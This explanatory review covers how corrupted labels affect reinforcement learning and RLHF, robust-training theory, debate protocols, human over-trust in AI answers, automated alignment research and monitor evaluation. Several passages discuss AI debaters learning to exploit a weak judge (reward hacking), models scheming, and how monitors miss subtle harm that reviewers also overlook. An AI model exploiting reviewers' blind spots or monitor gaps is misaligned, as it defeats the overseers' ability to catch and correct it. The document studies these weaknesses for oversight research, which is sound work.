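Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems while reversing the marks on a random share of the questions. With 40% reversed, the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no marks were reversed. At 50%, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, tolerated much less noise.

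In another experiment, they rewarded Qwen for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and it reached 70.2% before declining. The model could apparently do most of the maths already, and training mainly got it to use that ability, so the tolerance for bad labels may not be general. The test problems may even have been in its earlier training data. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites evidence that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

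Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance on short programming problems. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from how their scores compare. When they reversed the test results for all the attempts at a random 20% of problems, the final score stayed within one point of the score from training on unaltered results. At 30% it fell by about two points, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

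Reversing every label in a group of attempts exactly reverses what the model learns from that group, so if a fraction ε of groups is reversed, the average training signal is 1 − 2ε times the clean one. Other kinds of error did more harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the labels of 10% of attempts individually, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 with clean tests, though they did only two training runs with individual reversals. When a small AI model predicted the test results instead, the best score was 0.704.

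Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset of supposedly wrong answers. In an earlier study, a model trained on this dataset had come within 5% of the result from clean data on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct answer key, no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Algorithms designed to handle noise barely helped, even one that was given the true error rate.

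Zhu and Kang also studied human errors. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 6% to 12% less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

The two sides are closer at low error rates than their titles suggest, since a loss of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate is within the uncertainty of the more optimistic results. They differ mostly in the kind of error they tested. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the optimists tested random flips, while Zhu and Kang tested wrong answers that came from the model's own mistakes. A wrong answer key rewards only the particular wrong answer it contains, so if that is the model's most common mistake, training reinforces it. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned far more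 reward from the wrong key than from the right one. Keys filled with random numbers were even worse and left the model performing below where it started, so an error can do harm without matching the mistakes the model tends to make.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of the random case. It defines J as the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, and for random flips J is 1 − 2ε. In this model, accuracy rises when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and falls when J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy. The theory assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, that the model already gets the answer right sometimes, and that training can continue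 indefinitely without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Real training usually stops much sooner. According to Gupta and Joshi, models trained with a J of 0.3 in Rad and colleagues' own experiments scored about 15 or 16, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

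How much label corruption a model can tolerate also depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the answers to a varying share of training questions. With up to 30% of answers corrupted, the models did about as well as with clean answers. Qwen models held up on maths and science even at 70%. At 50%, Llama models got worse, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which their earlier training had probably covered less. Llama's reward during training hardly changed as the share of wrong answers rose, which suggests it was memorising them.

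| Study | Model and task | Errors | Result compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 40% of questions reversed at random | 72.0% against 75.9% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, code | 20% and 30% of groups reversed at random | About 1 and 2 points lower |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen, maths and science | Up to 70% wrong answers | Similar |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama; Qwen on graph puzzles | 50% wrong answers | Worse |
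| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 10% and 100% wrong answers from the model itself | 1.5 and 9.8 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Five larger models, database queries | 62% human errors | 6% to 12% lower |

Corrupted human labels probably resemble Zhu and Kang's errors more than random flips. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that studies of random noise usually redraw it on every attempt, so it averages out over training. A false entry in an answer key gives the same wrong mark every time. Systematic errors can slow training, stall it or make it collapse, and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that the overall error rate poorly predicts which of these will happen.

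### When corruption has a pattern

If errors depend on content, the flip formula can still help, but only if the developer applies it to each topic separately. Targeted corruption can corrupt more than half of the labels on a small topic while the overall rate stays low, and more data on other topics won't help.

More data may not be the best remedy for ordinary noise. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on 30% of the human labels in a preference dataset and had it label the rest. Giving more weight to the labels it was confident about produced a better model than training on all the human labels. However, the results come from single runs judged by an AI reward model, and confident labels are mostly about easy cases. The study is therefore weak evidence that a developer who needs human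 judgement on difficult cases can use fewer human labels.

If corrupted labels can follow any pattern, collecting more data cannot remove all the uncertainty they cause. Suppose 53% of votes favour A and up to 10% of all votes are corrupt. If that full 10% went to A, only (0.53 − 0.1)/0.9, or 48%, of honest votes favour A. If it went to B, the honest share for A is 0.53/0.9, or 59%. More votes in the same proportions would not show the developer which answer people prefer. At best, a robust method can keep the resulting loss proportional to the amount of corruption.

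### Treating corrupted labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R³M, which assumes that a few labels are badly wrong and the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every comparison its own allowance, δ:

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + δ)))

Here the gap is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A false label would normally force the reward model to change its scores, but a large allowance δ can account for the label instead. Each δ adds a penalty of λ|δ| to the loss so that the model doesn't account for every label this way. The penalty keeps most allowances at exactly zero, which is what it means to treat corrupted labels as sparse outliers.

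The best δ for each label has a simple formula, so the method adds almost no computation. If λ is 0.5, only labels to which the reward model gives less than a 50% chance get an allowance. A label with a 5% chance would normally influence the scores with a strength of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, and the allowance limits this to 0.5.

R³M treats honest dissent the same way it treats corrupted labels. If honest labellers split 73–27 on a pair, this setting would lead the reward model to estimate a preference of about 82%. Bukharin and colleagues found that R³M beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation even when they flipped no labels, and they infer that both datasets probably contain a small share of corrupted labels. That could be right, but Claude 3 chose the winners, and discounting sincere minorities might also produce responses that an AI judge favours. In three simulated robot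 tasks, where the true rewards were known, R³M beat the standard method under all three kinds of corruption, including one that imitated labellers who pay too much attention to recent events.

They also prove a guarantee. Suppose a dataset has n comparisons, s of them corrupted, and covers m combinations of prompt and response. The average squared error in the score gaps is then at most a constant times

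(s + m) / n

The theorem assumes a fixed, finite list of prompts and responses, single-turn conversations, rewards within a known range, and a limit on how far any one label can be distorted. It also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, except in the corrupted labels.

If the number of corrupted labels, s, grows more slowly than the total number of labels, n, the error shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. A thousand corrupted labels in a million would hardly matter. But if 1% of labels are always corrupt, s/n stays at 1% and the guarantee stops improving. The bound also limits only the average error over the dataset. An average squared error of 0.01 could mean that the score gap is exactly right on 99% of comparisons and off by a full point on the other 1%, which might all concern the same topic.

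### Guarantees against arbitrary corruption

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a stronger attacker, who inspects the whole dataset and can change a share ε of it, responses as well as labels, in any way. Their method fits a reward model, drops the share ε of comparisons that fit it worst, refits the model to the rest and repeats. It then looks for behaviour that would do well even under the least favourable reward model still consistent with the data.

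The loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, depends on how well the data cover the situations that matter. If the comparisons are informative about every feature that affects the reward, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the corruption rate ε. With weaker coverage it grows with the square root of ε or, under another condition, with its fourth root. Cutting corruption from 4% to 1% would reduce the bound on the loss by a factor of four, two or 1.4, respectively. These bounds are worst-case and include large multipliers that depend on the length of the task and the number of features, so they are a better guide to how the loss changes with corruption than to its size.

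The theorems assume that both rewards and transitions between situations are weighted sums of features the developer already knows. They also assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a known ε. Large language models don't obviously satisfy the first assumption. Like R³M, the trimming step can also discard honest dissent and overstate the majority preference. If honest labelers split 73–27, a developer who allowed for 10% corruption would discard 10 of the 27 dissenting votes and estimate a preference of 81%.

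*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to several AI agents, each with its own reward. It assumes the same kind of known features and a corrupted share below one half. The loss here is how much the agents could gain by changing their behaviour individually. It again grows roughly with ε when the data cover everything, and with √ε when the data cover only a stable set of strategies and each agent's departures from it. More data reduces the part of the loss that comes from having limited data, but not the part due to corruption. The first two of the paper's three algorithms would take impractically long to run, so it also gives a faster one that achieves a weaker kind of stability.

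In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the system learns while the labels arrive. In each of K rounds it acts, and a person compares the result with a fixed reference. An attacker sees each honest label and can reverse up to C of them in total. The method limits the influence of comparisons about which it knows little, and it sets that limit before it sees the label. Leaving other factors aside, the total loss over all rounds is at most about

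√K + C

The theorem assumes that the features are known and their contributions add up, that preferences become predictably stronger as the reward gap widens, and that C has a known upper limit. Over 10,000 rounds, 100 reversed labels would at most double the bound. If the attacker keeps reversing 1% of labels, the average loss per round never falls to zero, however long training lasts. Reversed labels can do more damage when the aim is to avoid rare disasters. If a system is judged on the worst 5% of outcomes, each reversed label can count up to 20 times as much, because an attacker can target the cases that decide the result.

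All three of these papers require the developer to supply ε or C, and the evidence on spam, AI use and sabotage supports only a rough estimate of either. The guarantee no longer applies if the estimate is too low, but overestimating means discarding more honest labels.

### Why one half is the limit without outside help

Suppose half of the labellers are honest and the other half report the opposite of the truth. If the two groups swapped roles, the developer would receive the same labels, so no calculation on those labels can show which group is honest. If the liars are in the majority, any method that relies on the majority will accept their labels, and agreement models have the same weakness.

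A few judgements from someone the developer trusts can break the tie. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that this works even when honest raters are a minority and everyone else colludes with full knowledge of how the honest ones behave. In their setting, raters score items for quality, and the aim is to pick out the best ones.

Honest raters roughly agree about which items are good, so they form one large cluster. Suppose 300 of 1,000 raters are honest. The dishonest raters may form their own perfectly consistent clusters, but 1,000 raters can form at most three separate clusters of 300. The trusted person therefore only has to find the best of three groups, rather than assess 1,000 people. If honest raters match the trusted person on 80% of yes-or-no questions, their group's answers should match on about 24 of 30. A group whose answers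 are unrelated to the truth would have less than a one in a thousand chance of matching on 24 or more.

Finding the clusters is harder, because in a large dataset two raters may not have rated any of the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues imagine a complete table with a row for each rater's favourite items, where the honest raters' rows would be nearly identical. Their algorithm fills in the missing entries by looking for a table with few distinct kinds of row. It also allows every rater the same number of favourites, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving top marks to half of the items.

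Let h be the honest share of raters, b the share of items that the developer wants to keep, and τ the acceptable loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. With at least 99% probability, the method succeeds if the numbers of ratings are at least a constant times

1 / (b h³ τ⁴) for each rater

log(1/(b h τ)) / (b τ²) for the trusted person

Neither number depends on how many raters or items there are, provided the two counts are similar. But each rater has to give far more ratings than the trusted person. If 40% of raters are honest and τ is 0.2, keeping the better half of the items takes, by the formulas, about 160 ratings from the trusted person and 20,000 from each rater, before multiplying by the unknown constants. If only 20% are honest, the trusted person's number rises to about 200, while each rater's goes up eightfold. Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' figure is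 probably higher than necessary. The theorem shows that an honest minority can be enough in principle, but as it stands it isn't a practical method.

The honest raters must also meet two conditions. Their errors must be independent, which rules out well-meaning people who all consult the same chatbot. And when the trusted person thinks one item is clearly better than another, honest raters must on average think so too. They can be harsher or more lenient than the trusted person, and quite unreliable. Raters who match the trusted person's yes-or-no verdict only 60% of the time still qualify, but the guaranteed limit on the loss is then six times τ.

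The second condition counts raters as honest only if they broadly agree with the developer. Sincere raters with different tastes would fall into another cluster, and the method would discard them along with the liars. The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the chosen items. With a τ of 0.2, worthless items could replace perfect ones in a fifth of the selection, so a saboteur who cared about only a few items could still get them through.

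## How much human error oversight methods can tolerate

Saboteurs look for the few items on which a check fails, and training pushes a model toward such items without anyone intending it. When a reviewer approves a bad output, training makes similar outputs more likely, whether the reviewer was dishonest, tired or mistaken. Reviewers' average error rate can therefore be low even if they often miss a trained model's faults.

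### Why a 1% error rate can be too high

Suppose reviewers would wrongly approve 1% of a model's outputs. If the model writes 100 independent outputs for a task, the chance that reviewers would wrongly approve at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 outputs it is 99%.

The damage from wrongly approved outputs depends on how common good outputs are. Assume reviewers approve every good output, and that the bad outputs they approve make up 1% of all outputs. If half of all outputs are good, only about 2% of approved outputs are bad (0.01/0.51). On a task so hard that one output in 1,000 is good, about 91% of approved outputs are bad (0.01/0.011). Wrong answer keys are overrepresented among hard exam questions for the same reason.

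Selecting outputs by score can amplify the effect of reviewers' errors. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad but reviewers score them above every good output, as they might with a false proof that skips the difficult step. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 outputs then yields a bad one about 63% of the time.

If reviewers' errors are independent, a second reviewer cuts that 63% to 1%, but if the same outputs fool everyone, it stays at 63%. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic errors, which recur whenever the same kind of question comes up. It suggests studying whether it helps to give more weight to confident reviewers or to let reviewers discuss an item before they rate it.

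### Debate and the smallest questions

Scalable oversight methods try to reduce hard questions to ones people can answer reliably. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about whether an output is correct, and a person judges the outcome.

Suppose an AI system called Alice claims that a large program has no security holes, and another, Bob, disputes it. Alice divides her claim into ten smaller ones about parts of the program, and Bob picks one to challenge. She divides that one into ten, he picks again, and after three rounds they reach a claim about a few lines of code, which a person checks. There are 1,000 such small claims, but the person checks only one. If the original claim is false, at least one of its parts is false too, so Bob can keep picking false parts until he reaches one that the person will reject. If the original claim is true, every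 small claim is true and Alice wins whichever parts Bob picks.

This works only if the person answers the last question correctly. If people wrongly reject 1% of true small claims, they will reject about ten of the 1,000, and Bob can win against a true claim by steering the debate to any one of them. If the errors are independent, only about one in 23,000 true claims of this size would have none.

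### Letting the critic overrule some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that accounts for such traps. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. This ε includes honest mistakes, so it differs from the corruption rate that earlier sections also call ε.

Under the new rule, Bob chooses up to a share ε of all questions, and if the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. The real errors could be anywhere, so Alice must be able to win no matter which questions he chooses. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors on any share ε of the questions.

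Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. Suppose also that Alice's claim requires most of 1,000 test results to be favourable. If 950 are, she can still prove it, because Bob can't bring the number below 850. If only 550 are, he can bring it down to 450, and she loses even though her claim is true. Her argument about the program also fails, because it needs all 1,000 small claims to hold and Bob has to overrule only one. An honest debater can therefore prove a claim only if the evidence would still be sufficient after Bob had overruled as many answers as he could. A larger ε makes the method safer but reduces the number of true claims it can establish.

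Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai gave the example of a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, where ε is a share of all possible programs. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overrule every one of them. Wei Dai asked whether Bob can choose which questions to overrule after seeing the main question, and Bob can in the version that Irving sets out step by step.

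A full list of overruled questions would be far too long to write down, so in that version Irving instead saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Cliff decides whether to overrule any given question, and the developer resets him after each answer so that he can't change his strategy during the debate. The developer also samples questions to check that Cliff doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving is unsure how much of the guarantee holds if the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do.

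### Which questions ε describes, and how to measure it

People's error rate may be very different on the questions that debate produces than on the questions they normally meet. Suppose people are measured to get 0.5% of ordinary questions wrong. Debaters who train for long enough might learn to end 80% of debates on questions from that 0.5%. People would then judge 80% of debates wrongly, even though the measurement was accurate for ordinary questions.

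A developer can instead record the questions that trained debaters reach and measure ε on those. In this example, ε would then have to be at least 80%, and Alice could prove hardly anything. The questions may also change whenever the debaters train further. Irving acknowledges that the limit on human error remains an assumption for either set of questions.

Wei Dai mainly objected that experiments can't verify ε, because many important questions have no known answers to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, and that this gives some idea of ε if the developer also knows which questions to sample. Otherwise, the developer could raise ε until the method stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

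The first reply seems sound for errors that time and expertise can fix. If an ordinary judge disagrees with a careful team on 15 of 500 questions and the team is right each time, the judge's error rate is at least 3%. If the team shares the judge's mistakes on another ten, the true rate is 5%, but the comparison still shows 3%. The second reply bases ε on the developer's resources, which don't necessarily reflect how often people are wrong.

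Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation tends to produce errors in a predictable direction. He suggested having AI systems research these errors, but they would first have to be aligned enough (wanting nearly what people want) to do that research honestly.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a later theoretical paper, makes different assumptions about human error. It considers a person who questions one AI system through a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 25% of the time and five independent checks at most about 0.1% of the time. Anyone applying the method still has to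 measure both rates, and repeating a check helps little if the person misunderstands it in the same way each time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate protocol with worst-case guarantees for problems that are stable enough, which roughly means that small changes in the answers don't greatly change the conclusion. It also proves that the protocol is the best possible in a strong sense, unless human judgements have further structure that a protocol could use.

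### What people do when they check an AI's answer

Experiments suggest that one common systematic error is trusting the AI. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, which encouraged researchers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the study's transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*.

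On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer otherwise.

A person who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without really checking the model's answers. Suppose the person knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%, while the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If the person defers instead of guessing, the pair scores 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7). On questions so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the pair scores 70%, the same as the model alone, because the person contributes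 nothing.

The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since harder questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers anyway. The pattern also didn't appear in the study's other task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and so could rarely know the answer already.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people on Prolific used GPT-3.5 to help them answer hard two-option questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who used it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

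In the main experiment, which gave people much more time, 106 British freelancers answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

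GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. Participants scored 74% without its suggestions and 73% with them, so even after hours of research they were no more accurate than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Many seem to have treated not finding contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

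GPT-4's suggestions may have failed because they were mediocre. For the 12 questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would have helped a non-expert find the right answer. The models were also old, the participants weren't experts, and neither experiment tested multi-round debate.

Earlier experiments found that people judge better after a debate than after hearing one AI adviser, but the adviser in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was a bad strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model that argued for its own best answer. That comparison is harder and more realistic, because people have good reason to trust a model that is usually right.

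More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging about people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose title states its main result, tested human and AI judges with debates on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The AI judges varied; in one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

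### Hidden errors in automated alignment research

Errors matter more if AI systems do the research used to decide whether their successors are safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more alignment research, and people combine the results to estimate whether the next model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

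Much of this research involves judgements with no clear test, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. People judge such questions unreliably, and agents trained on people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

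The errors would also be correlated, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the next model is scheming. Ten studies then all find nothing wrong. Each study would always find nothing wrong if the model were safe, and would find nothing wrong half the time if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every study finds nothing wrong whether or not the model is scheming. The probability then falls only to about 9%, and a thousand more studies of the same kind would barely lower it.

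In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Waiting to be proved wrong is riskier in alignment research, because a developer who trusts an overoptimistic estimate may release a dangerous model. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, likewise thinks much depends on whether alignment research has tasks that give fairly direct feedback without much danger.

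Bowkis and colleagues argue that oversight methods such as debate would help only partly. Some of the smaller questions that these methods break a problem into would still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) made a more optimistic case a few months earlier. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks developers only need an AI system that is as good at alignment research as people are and more trustworthy. He argues that people could still understand its work, since this is their own field, and could have it replicate important results many times. But Leike also reports little progress in overseeing difficult judgements without clear tests, despite much of a year's work on the problem. Replication would catch a lucky result or a coding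 error, but not a false assumption shared by every replication.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) separates experimental research from conceptual research. A developer might safely automate a lot of experimental research first, then use the results to help automate conceptual research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner give experimental evidence for the optimistic side in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, in smaller models, and used benchmarks to measure what worked. The agents' leading methods improved on the untrained models for all ten faults, on tests the agents had never seen. These methods also beat experienced researchers' best ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed any. However, the researchers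 couldn't revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

This shows that agents can do useful alignment research where a good test exists. Chen and colleagues chose such tasks deliberately, and they acknowledge that the danger is greater on tasks without one. Some of their benchmarks use an AI judge to grade answers, so those results depend on the judge's accuracy.

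Nobody has measured how many errors in AI-written alignment research get past expert reviewers. Researchers may learn to trust such work less, which would reduce false confidence but waste much of the work that automation was supposed to provide.

### Testing a monitor with wrong labels

Wrong labels can also make an AI monitor look much better or worse than it is. A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it fails to flag. Suppose a test contains 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 80 of those and nothing else, so its true miss rate is 20%. The measured rate depends on which labels are wrong:

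| Errors in the human labels | Actions labelled harmful | Of these, not flagged | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1% of harmless actions labelled harmful | 199 | 119 | 60% |
| 20 harmful actions overlooked at random | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 15 of the monitor's 20 misses overlooked | 85 | 5 | 6% |

The last row shows the most dangerous case, even though 99.85% of its labels are correct. Reviewers overlooked only 15 harmful actions, but the monitor missed the same ones, presumably because the harm was subtle. If reviewers overlook that many actions or more at random, the monitor's measured miss rate stays correct on average, but it falls to zero if they accept the monitor's verdicts.

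The errors in the second row make a monitor look worse than it is, but a developer can easily correct them by having experts recheck the 119 actions that reviewers called harmful and the monitor passed. The 15 overlooked actions in the last row are harder to find because they are among 9,915 that reviewers called harmless and the monitor passed. A random sample of 300 of these would include at least one of the 15 only about 37% of the time, and the expert would still have to recognise it. OpenAI says its monitor caught everything employees reported, but that comparison also leaves out any harm that both the employees and the monitor missed.

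Reviewers are especially likely to overlook harm when it is rare. UK AISI notes that a person who audits AI actions may see almost only harmless ones, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and proposes research on ways to reduce this problem. A developer can also plant known harmful actions in the test, like gold questions, although planted actions may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Replacing human labels with AI feedback

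If people are this unreliable, a developer might prefer AI judges, which don't get tired or rent out their accounts and can label far more items. Leike describes an automated audit in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model and another judges the result. He calls it very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment, and says it has been useful in making Anthropic's models safer.

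Training against an AI judge still rewards whatever the judge wrongly approves. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train a stronger model with feedback from a weaker AI judge. It concludes that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words per argument prevented this, but left a critic less room to explain a subtle error.

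*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that a weak AI judge labels a stronger model's answers better after a debate. But it cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate always fell as the other system grew stronger.

The argument against AI feedback is that it still depends on human labels, though indirectly. Developers usually train AI judges partly on human preferences and test them against human labels, which may share the judges' blind spots. The dependence shrinks a lot when a program can check the answer, as with a formal proof, but someone still has to confirm that the program checks the right thing.

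Moving the dependence still helps, because it can leave a developer with far fewer human labels to protect. At $5 a label, a million human comparisons cost $5 million. If an AI judge makes the comparisons and 2,000 human labels are used to test the judge, the developer can spend $250 on each human label and still save 90%, before the cost of running the AI. At $250 a label, the developer could pay experts to work slowly, without AI, under its own supervision.

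Relying on fewer human labels is risky because each one matters more. A topic that makes up 0.1% of the data would have about 1,000 human labels in the full set but only about two in the test of the judge. If the judge were wrong about that topic, two labels would probably not reveal it, and the judge would repeat the mistake in all 1,000 comparisons. The developer would have to decide in advance which small topics matter most and collect extra human labels for them.
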